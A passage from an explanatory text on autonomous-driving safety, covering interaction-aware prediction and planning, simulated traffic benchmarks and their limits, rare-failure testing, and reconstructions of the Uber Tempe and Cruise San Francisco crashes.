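Tolstaya and colleagues also use mutual information to measure how strongly two road users affect each other. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one vehicle's path reduces uncertainty about the other's. In the example, uncertainty about whether a driver will yield falls from 0.88 bits to 0.47 bits once we know what the car will do, so the mutual information is 0.41 bits. It would be zero if drivers yielded equally often whatever the car did. The team uses the measure to find recorded scenes where drivers interact strongly, which are useful for training and testing.

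### When the other driver decides first

A forecast that takes the car's plan into account can still be wrong about cause and effect. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that such forecasts can be overconfident about how much the car influences other people, which makes them risky for a planner to use.

Suppose instead that 30% of approaching drivers yield whatever the car does, and the other 70% never yield. The human drivers in the log can usually tell which is which, perhaps from a nod. They edge forward for 75% of the drivers who will yield and for about 4% of the others. In this version, edging forward has no effect on whether anyone yields, but the log contains exactly the same percentages as before.

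| Action | Drivers who yield in the log | Drivers who would yield if edging forward persuades them | Drivers who would yield if they have already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge forward | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Wait | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If drivers have already decided, a car that relies on the 90% figure will edge out in front of people who yield only 30% of the time. The plain forecast of 30% was wrong for both actions in the first version, but it is right for both in this one. We can't tell from these percentages which version is true. A network could do better if its cameras picked up the nod, but otherwise more recordings would not help.

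De Haan's team drew the same distinction with the brake light, between observing a variable and setting it. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend treating the car's plan as an intervention. Engineers could measure the effect directly by having cars edge forward at random, but that would test a risky manoeuvre on the public.

### Robots that freeze in a crowd

The planner that waits indefinitely has the "freezing robot" problem, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described for robots moving through crowds. In complex enough surroundings, a typical planner finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

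Trautman and Krause argued that a robot gets stuck in a crowd because its planner ignores how people move aside for one another and for the robot. They argued that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with it, even though each person's possible positions spread out over time until they cover the whole floor. If a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards a robot in a corridor, even a perfect forecast of where each would walk if the robot were not there leaves no gap. The robot can find a path only if its planner accounts for people making room.

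Their solution is to forecast the paths of the robot and the people together. The method starts with separate forecasts and then makes any combination of paths less probable if two of them come close at the same moment. For two paths a distance d apart, it multiplies the probability by:

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect, and h sets the safety margin. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates.

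In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of floor. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. At about one person per square metre, this cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which probably influenced the crowd, although the team tried to keep conditions the same for every method.

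Better forecasts alone have helped less. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) equipped a self-balancing robot with a leading machine-learning model for predicting how people move, then tested it among people in a laboratory. The forecasts remained accurate, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when it assumed that everyone would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

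### Planning for the other driver's response

For cars, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treated the problem somewhat like a game in which one player moves and the other responds. They assume that a human driver acts to maximise a reward, for example for making progress and avoiding collisions, and they estimate this reward from recorded driving. The car considers a plan, works out the driver's best response and scores the two together. In the notation that Sadigh and colleagues use, the car picks its actions u_R to maximise

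R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), where u_H*(x, u_R) is the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current situation, u_H is the driver's actions, and R_R and R_H are the rewards of the car and the driver. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle would use a fixed u_H, so its prediction of the driver's actions would be the same whatever the car planned to do.

In simulation, the car merged in front of a human driver, who then slowed down. It also blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to let another driver go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. A study with human participants suggested that the car could get people to respond as it had planned.

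People do not always choose the best response, so *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the person's reward for that action. In the waiting-car example, drivers would yield 90% of the time if yielding were worth 2.2 units of reward more than continuing, and 10% of the time if it were worth 2.2 less. The car can also act to learn about a particular driver, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. The team found that this worked significantly better than only watching. Inching forward is also a small intervention, and such interventions can separate cause from coincidence.

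*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) objected that planners based on game theory were starting to make cars more aggressive, and that this aggression would influence people, who are not perfectly rational. It proposed building courtesy into the planner, and reported that courtesy also helps explain how human drivers behave in recorded traffic. The bus crash illustrates a related danger. If a car moves out because its planner predicts that somebody will brake, and that person doesn't, the car is already in the way.

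### How current systems combine prediction and planning

*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most forecasting methods still don't account for what the car itself will do. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. Some systems forecast everyone's movements and the car's plan in a single step, which assumes all the drivers share one goal. Others make a separate forecast for each plan the car might follow, which takes a lot of computing.

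The INTERACT planner reduces that computation by assuming that people react more to a car's general intention, such as merging early or staying in lane, than to its exact path. It picks five different intentions and forecasts once how the surrounding traffic would respond to each. It then refines each plan, penalizing changes that move it too far from the original.

The developers tested it on nuPlan and on interPlan, a set of harder scenes built on the same simulator. To see how much forecasting reactions helped, they replaced these forecasts with learned ones that ignored the car's plan. In 30 simulated lane changes, the score fell from 89.1 to 84.7 out of 100. The car caused no collisions with either kind of forecast, but it made less progress with the ones that ignored its plan, a mild form of freezing. Assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction gave 85.3, slightly better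 than the learned forecasts that ignored the plan. On another set of difficult scenes, ignoring the plan made almost no difference. Forecasting reactions therefore seems to help only when the car needs somebody to make room, and 30 scenes are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

Without the penalty for straying from the original plan, the car made more progress on the difficult scenes, but its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points. Distelzweig and colleagues expected this, because each forecast describes how people would respond to the original plan and becomes unreliable as the plan changes. A developer who validated the forecasts without a planner would miss this failure, which arises only when a planner searches for plans that make the forecast look favourable.

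Computing time is another obstacle. Based on the developers' reported times, one plan takes about a quarter of a second even if the computer handles all five intentions at once, while Zoox updates its forecasts every tenth of a second.

A planner may not need explicit forecasts. TerraZero, which learned to drive by practising in large-scale simulation with copies of itself, had the highest score in the comparison on nuPlan's standard scenes, at 94.2. INTERACT scored 93.2, only about a point more than Dauner's rule-based PDM-Closed, which uses constant-speed forecasts. All these results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

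Zoox was already working on this kind of forecast before the crash. Its engineers told Amazon Science that they were connecting the planner to the forecaster to predict how others would respond to each action the vehicle might take. In one demonstration, the system's prediction of whether other cars would yield depended on when the Zoox vehicle entered a junction. The engineers said this was research they were preparing for production. Neither the article nor the recall filing shows whether the robotaxi in Las Vegas was using it.

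### Whether people treat a driverless car differently

All these methods learn how people respond from past encounters, mostly with human-driven vehicles. If people treat driverless cars differently, such as by cutting in because they expect the car to brake, the forecasts will be wrong, and checking them against the old recordings won't expose the error. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, criticise earlier surveys for neglecting the closely related question of whether models of road users stay valid when somebody intervenes in the traffic.

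The cafeteria trial gives some indirect evidence that a machine's appearance affects how people respond to it. Trautman and colleagues found that diners in a crowd barely noticed the first version of the robot, which had a camera about a metre off the ground and a laptop on top. People responded well after the team added a sun hat, a tablet computer for a face, and camera arms that gave it roughly the shape of a human torso. Poddar and colleagues also list a robot's novelty among the reasons why forecasts of pedestrians are hard to transfer to real machines. Neither study involved cars, so neither shows how drivers behave around a robotaxi.

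The same question arises for Zoox's training data, which its engineers told Amazon Science came from a test fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders. These look like ordinary cars apart from their sensors. The vehicle that crashed was a purpose-built Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A driver coming out of a driveway might hesitate longer on seeing one than on seeing a Toyota. Nothing in Zoox's filing suggests that this happened in Las Vegas, but recordings from the Toyotas could not have ruled it out.

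## Simulated traffic and whether its results can be trusted

After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox relied partly on simulation to decide where its robotaxis could resume service. Simulation allows closed-loop tests in which nobody can get hurt, and engineers can repeat one dangerous encounter thousands of times with small changes. But the simulated drivers, roads and cameras are models too, and their errors can make test results misleading. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two such problems. False confidence occurs when the simulator is easier than real driving and hides real failures. False alarms occur when a car fails in simulation but would not fail on the road.

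### Log replay and the car behind that cannot brake

Log replay can produce both errors. Suppose a recorded driver is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. Three seconds into the recording, the driver brakes to a stop at 3 metres per second squared. The car behind starts braking equally hard one second later and stops 5 metres from the driver's car.

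Now a policy takes the driver's place and brakes just as hard, but two seconds earlier, perhaps because it is more cautious about a pedestrian. It would stop 30 metres before the point where the human stopped. The replayed car behind still brakes at its recorded time, so it hits the ego vehicle while travelling 9 metres per second faster. A real driver with the same one-second delay would again have stopped 5 metres short, so the crash is an artefact of the replay.

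nuPlan avoids this by counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. But a rule that ignores every rear-end collision would also miss those the ego vehicle causes by braking for no reason.

Replay can also make a bad policy look good. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the recorded car merge, the gap will open in every replay whatever the ego vehicle does, although on a real road it might never appear. Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a policy trained this way can learn to wait for a guaranteed gap instead of negotiating for one.

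Yadav and Meisen therefore trained their network among a mixture of reactive and replayed cars, but still tested it with log replay. With reactive agents, a low score could have come from either the network or the simulated drivers. Compared with training on recordings alone, their method reduced collisions by up to 27% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% at busy intersections in another dataset. The network got better at avoiding traffic that never gives way, but these tests didn't measure whether it could negotiate a merge.

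The simplest reactive agents follow rules, as nuPlan's do. According to Rahmani and colleagues, such rules reproduce important overall traffic patterns but not the variety among individual drivers. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed cars are far more aggressive than people are, while rule-based ones are too accommodating. A policy that pushes into small gaps would therefore do badly among replayed cars and well among rule-based ones, and neither result would be much evidence of how it would do in real traffic.

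### Scoring simulated drivers by their resemblance to real ones

Learned reactive agents are meant to behave more like people. They are networks trained on recorded traffic, much like the forecasting networks in the previous section, but the simulator uses their predictions to move simulated road users. Waymo started the Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 so that researchers could compare these agents.

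1. The entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement.
2. It generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, including Waymo's own car.
3. For each road user, software makes histograms of speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions, departures from the road and several other measures across the 32 versions.
4. The software looks up how probable each histogram makes what the road user really did, and combines the results in a weighted average.

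For example, if a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range as the recorded speed, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. This rewards variety, because a model that always predicts the same future gets almost no credit when the driver did something else. Montali and colleagues found that one network scored 11% higher when its 32 versions differed than when they were identical.

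In the 2023 results, a simulation in which everyone moved randomly scored 0.155, and one in which everyone kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287. The best entry scored 0.645. A copy of what actually happened scored only 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. The current scoring, described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, also includes how often vehicles run red lights.

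A high score does not show that the simulated drivers would respond correctly to a new manoeuvre. Models are scored against recordings of how people responded to what Waymo's car actually did, so a model can score well without responding to anything else. The entrant's model also controls Waymo's car during the test, so the car tends to do what the model predicts. Waymo requires entrants to keep the part that moves its car separate from the part that moves everyone else, so that the simulated traffic could in principle be used with new driving software, but the challenge doesn't test whether this works. Montali and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest testing the traffic models with a driving policy that the entrant does not control.

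They also found that some entries were designed to avoid collisions, in one case by discarding simulated futures that contained them. If Waymo's car caused some of those collisions, removing them makes the car look safer than it is. Real traffic also includes distracted drivers who crash, although few appear in Waymo's recordings.

The score is flawed even as a measure of resemblance, because it penalises a model for not copying mistakes in the data. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that in 5,000 recorded scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the recordings show normal driving. Cornelisse then scored two imaginary models. One copied the recorded paths exactly, errors included, and the other copied them but never collided or left the road. The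 second scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The exact rank is uncertain because the two models' scores came from training scenes and the leaderboard's from test scenes.

The software also does not score timing, though timing may be the most important factor when a car merges. It pools all the moments of a run, so a simulated driver who brakes at the wrong time can score as well as one who brakes at the right time if the speeds and accelerations over the whole run are similar.

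### ReactSim-Bench: changing what the car does

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, June 2026) tests for the missing ability by changing what the automated car does in a recorded nuPlan scene and checking whether the simulated drivers around it respond safely.

To find suitable manoeuvres, the team ran a planning network 16 times in each of many busy scenes. Software discarded paths that were too close to the recorded one, left the road, were physically impossible or did not affect anyone else. People then checked the rest and kept one path per scene. This left 2,636 eight-second scenes. In 937 the car follows roughly its recorded path but at a different speed, in 900 it shifts sideways (by changing lanes, for instance), and in 799 it goes in a different direction.

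When the researchers replayed the other road users' recorded movements, at least one road user collided with the car in 83% of the scenes, so the simulated drivers have to react in most of these scenes. The team chose manoeuvres that would conflict with the recorded traffic, so the figure doesn't estimate how often log replay fails in general.

Zhang and colleagues trained six traffic models on the same data and tested each in two ways. In one test, the model controlled every vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. In the second, the automated car followed its new path and the model controlled only the other vehicles. The collision columns give the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the automated car and were at fault.

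| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded paths | Collisions when the model controls every vehicle | Collisions when the car follows a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

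All six models did much better than log replay, so they had learned something about reacting. But the three that matched the recordings best had 11 to 15 times as many collisions once they no longer controlled the automated car. Even these three had about one at-fault collision for every seven scenes. In one example, the automated car merged from a ramp earlier than it had in the recording. CATK's driver slowed down too little and hit it, while CTG's driver barely departed from the recorded path.

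How closely the simulated vehicles matched the recordings was a poor guide to these reactions. MTR's vehicles strayed about three times as far from the recorded paths as SMART's did, yet had almost the same number of collisions. However, MTR might have had more collisions if its vehicles had been limited to turns a real car could make, since they turned more sharply than that in 14% of time steps.

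Zhang and colleagues also found that most models reacted better when they updated their predictions more than once a second. In Waymo's challenge, frequent updates tend to lower the score, because small errors build up and the model has no unexpected behaviour to respond to. A developer who tuned a model for the challenge could therefore make it worse at reacting.

The benchmark has its own version of the log-replay problem. It fixes the automated car's new path in advance, so the car keeps going even when another driver fails to yield. A real driving policy might brake and avoid the crash, so these collision counts could be higher than those from a complete simulation.

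ReactSim-Bench tests how simulated drivers respond to new manoeuvres, but there are no recordings of how people would have responded to them. It can therefore only check that the simulated drivers stay safe, obey the direction of traffic and move in physically possible ways. A simulated driver with perfect attention would get an excellent score, but a policy tested among such drivers would seem safer than it is. Waymo's challenge does measure resemblance to people, but not in new situations. A simulator needs drivers that respond to new manoeuvres as people would, and passing both tests would not prove that it has them.

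### Generating what the cameras and lidar would see

The simulators in these benchmarks represent road users as boxes on a map, but an end-to-end network needs camera images, and many vehicles also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Traditional simulators such as CARLA draw artificial scenes. Newer ones, such as NVIDIA's NuRec, reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from wherever the ego vehicle goes. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, instead generates camera and lidar data with a network based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for creating interactive scenes.

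A reconstruction is most accurate near the path of the recording vehicle. If the ego vehicle overtakes a car that the cameras saw only from behind, the software has to generate the front. Generated vehicles can look convincing and still be less accurate than an imperfect reconstruction. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately several methods draw vehicles by leaving some camera frames out of the reconstruction and rendering the same views. The typical error in a pixel's brightness was about 16% of the full range for World Engine, a leading system that replaces whole vehicles with generated ones. It was about 14% for a plain reconstruction and about 13% for Hu's system, which repairs only the parts that the cameras had not seen well.

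Small visual details in a simulation can affect how a system drives. In most reconstructed scenes, a car's brake lights and turn signals keep their recorded appearance, and NuRec can only replay the recorded signals. If a simulated car brakes when the real one did not, its brake lights may stay off. Hu's team ran 288 difficult scenes with and without lights that matched what the simulated cars were doing. The lights changed the path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of the scenes, and the path of openpilot, another driving system, in 22%. Both systems therefore respond to the lights, but the test does not show that the lights brought their driving closer to what they would do on a real road, because nobody drove these scenes in reality.

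The team also compared the simulated drivers' reactions with those in the recordings. With World Engine, drivers began to react at about the right time. The simulated and real distributions of time to collision at that moment overlapped by 95%. But the distributions of peak acceleration or braking overlapped by only 58%, because the simulated drivers reacted about twice as strongly as real ones (a median of 4.7 against 2.3 metres per second squared). Drivers in another system, RealEngine, slowed down in 73% of their reactions, compared with 46% in the recordings. A policy that cuts in too closely could still do well when tested among drivers who brake this readily.

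Hu's own system raised the overlap for peak acceleration to 87%, partly because the team had trained its simulated drivers with rewards for matching the same three measures used in the test. The policy controlling the ego vehicle also drove differently from the human in the recordings, so the simulated drivers should not have behaved exactly as the recorded ones did. As with Waymo's challenge, close agreement is reassuring but cannot show that each reaction was right.

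Robot developers have begun to test policies in learned world models too. A video network receives the robot's intended action and generates the next camera image, the policy uses that image to choose another action, and the cycle repeats. This avoids having to program how cloth folds or a cup slides, which is difficult in an ordinary simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared results from such a model with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, and reported that the model could predict which policies would do better. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but it does not give how often a robot will drop things. The network may also show a successful grasp where a real gripper would have slipped, especially if most of its training videos show grasps that worked.

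### How often researchers compare simulation with reality

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much evidence there is for driving simulators in general. It covers 235 studies that all tried to measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality in testing.

| What the studies did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality | 132 | 56% |
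| Measured the quality of sensor data or perception | 107 | 46% |
| Measured the car's speed, path or other driving behaviour | 96 | 41% |
| Measured safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses | 34 | 14% |
| Reported no evaluation procedure | 13 | 6% |

A study can appear in several rows. The comparisons with reality often use recordings. Only 50 studies, about one in five, both included experiments with physical vehicles or equipment and compared their results with a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real.

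The low number for safety outcomes matters most for validation. If a detector finds pedestrians equally often in real and simulated images, that supports using the simulator to test the detector, but it doesn't establish that a car which avoids a crash in simulation would avoid it on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers would need evidence about how commands, motion and later observations affect one another to establish that. Earlier work they cite found that only some failures from simulation recurred on the corresponding physical vehicle, and that different simulators could give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

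The figures describe what researchers compared, not how closely simulation matched reality. They also leave out unpublished work, and car companies may have much better evidence about their own simulators than appears in journals.

### Searching for rare failures

Even a perfect simulator would spend most of its time on uneventful driving. Engineers therefore write dangerous scenes by hand, such as a car running a red light just as the vehicle being tested crosses. A fixed script can fail if the tested vehicle arrives earlier or later than the engineer expected. The other car then passes through an empty junction, and the lack of a collision looks like a success.

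Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, built a program that tracks the ego vehicle and adjusts the other cars so that the intended encounter still happens. It can change a car's speed or route, or give its role to another car. It records separately whether the encounter took place and how the policy handled it. In tests with an assertive and a cautious rule-based policy, the program produced the encounter three times out of three in all six types of scene. A scripted method averaged one out of three for red-light running and for cut-ins.

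Adaptive stress testing automates the search for the dangerous scene itself. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed it around 2015 to test a system that prevents aircraft collisions. A learning program controls the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements or the errors in a sensor. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable event it uses. If x₁ to x_T are the events in a run, it looks for the failure with the highest value of

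log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each event given what has happened so far. The penalty steers the search away from absurd cases, such as a pedestrian who sprints backwards into the car, towards failures that might plausibly occur. The result is an example for engineers to study, and it does not tell them how often the car will crash.

Importance sampling can estimate that rate. Engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulator and then give each crash less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of a run x in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate from n runs is

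(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the runs that ended in a crash

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 natural runs, and the policy crashes in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 0.00002, or one in 50,000 runs. In the altered simulator, a car cuts in during half of the runs, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes will occur, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, the same as the true rate. Seeing 100 crashes in natural runs would take about 5 million runs, 5,000 times as many.

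This speed depends on knowing in advance what is dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes once in 100,000 runs for a reason unrelated to cut-ins. The altered simulator will probably not produce such a crash in 1,000 runs. If it does, the crash gets a weight of about 2, because runs without a cut-in are now half as common. That raises the estimate a hundredfold, from 0.00002 to about 0.002.

Real traffic has too many possible events for anyone to choose the altered probabilities by hand. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in Nature in 2023, trained a network to choose them by deciding when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. The network could learn nothing about crashes from most moments of driving, so the researchers removed those moments from its training data and kept the ones that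 could lead to a crash. They then reweighted the results, and tested a real car on closed tracks among virtual traffic. They reported that this evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in natural traffic.

The reweighted result still depends on p, the model of natural traffic, which the researchers built from recordings of human driving. If sharp cut-ins really happen three times in 10,000 runs in the example above, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many runs the engineers simulate. The result also depends on how the simulated driver behaves after cutting in. If that driver speeds up to make room when a real one would brake, a crash could become a near miss in the simulation, and the reweighting cannot correct for that.

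## The Uber and Cruise crashes: harm from what the car did after an error

Most of the tests described so far score a collision as a failure, whatever the car does afterwards. On a real road the car must still act after a collision, and in San Francisco in 2023 a robotaxi badly injured a woman by what it did after hitting her. Five years earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car killed a pedestrian its sensors had detected more than five seconds before the impact. Investigators reconstructed both crashes to fractions of a second, so we can trace each error through the parts of the ADS that relied on it.

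### Tempe: a pedestrian with no past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

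| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between those two predictions |
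| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
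| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator took hold of the wheel |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever her label changed, the system treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, which would also have kept her out of the car's path.

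Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her crossing only from her movement, and only while it kept that label.

Her positions were enough to predict her path. According to the NTSB's measurements, she walked about 10 feet in the first 1.7 seconds after the radar detected her. At that speed, she would cover about 22 more feet in the 3.9 seconds left before impact, which would take her across the next lane and well into the car's.

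Frame-by-frame label accuracy does not measure this kind of failure well. Suppose two systems designed like Uber's each detect a pedestrian for 5.6 seconds at ten frames a second and label 28 of the 56 frames correctly, an accuracy of 50%. In the first, right and wrong labels alternate, so it never has more than one position from which to predict the pedestrian's path. The second makes all its errors first, then has 2.8 seconds of unbroken tracking, enough to predict the crossing and stop.

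### One second without braking

Uber's engineers had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision needed harder or faster braking than these limits allowed, the system did not brake for a second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path or waited for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

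If the system still could not avoid the collision after the delay, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The delay probably made less difference than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres, or 1.2 seconds, from the point of impact, and the brakes would have needed about 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the system had started braking immediately but within its limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The system had already lost most of the time available for a gentle stop because its earlier predictions were wrong.

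Harder braking could still have helped. Volvo simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. It would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, prevented the collision in 17 cases, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had arranged for Volvo's system to switch off whenever its own was driving, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

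### The operator was part of the system being tested

Whether the one-second delay was reasonable depends on how reliably the operator would take over. The table compares braking at once with waiting, using invented harm scores. A needless emergency stop scores 1, a real hazard that the software or the operator handles in time scores 10, and one that neither handles in time scores 1,000. In this example, one alarm in 100 is real.

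| | Brake at once | Wait, with an operator who handles 99% of real hazards | Wait, with an operator who handles 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the hazard is real | 10 | 20 | 347 |
| Cost if the alarm is false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per alarm | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

Waiting causes less harm than braking at once when the operator is more attentive, because it avoids 99 needless stops for every real hazard. With the less attentive operator, waiting causes about three times as much harm as braking at once, even though the software and its rate of false alarms are the same.

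Unexpected stops can cause crashes, as they did when motorcyclists hit two Zoox vehicles from behind. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say in its report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

In Tempe, the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid her.

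People are poor at watching for rare failures, and research that the NTSB cites found that they get worse as failures become rarer. More reliable software can therefore make a car with a human operator more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the operator misses 1% of these mistakes. The operator then misses a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, but the operator relaxes and misses 30% of its mistakes, the operator misses one about every 33,000 hours.

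Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Those trips tested the software and the operators together, so they could not show how the software would perform with nobody watching the road.

Uber had also weakened human oversight of its cars. About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through these checks.

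The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by the phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

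### San Francisco: a collision that the car misread

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped for a twentieth of a second, and then pulled over with her underneath it.

Most of the public evidence is in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024). It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two documents and disputed parts of Exponent's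 account. The speeds and times below come from the filing and Koopman's paper.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the robotaxi's lane and entered the Nissan's, where she soon paused |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane |
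| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hit her and registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | – | It began to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | It detected a wheel-speed fault and began to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

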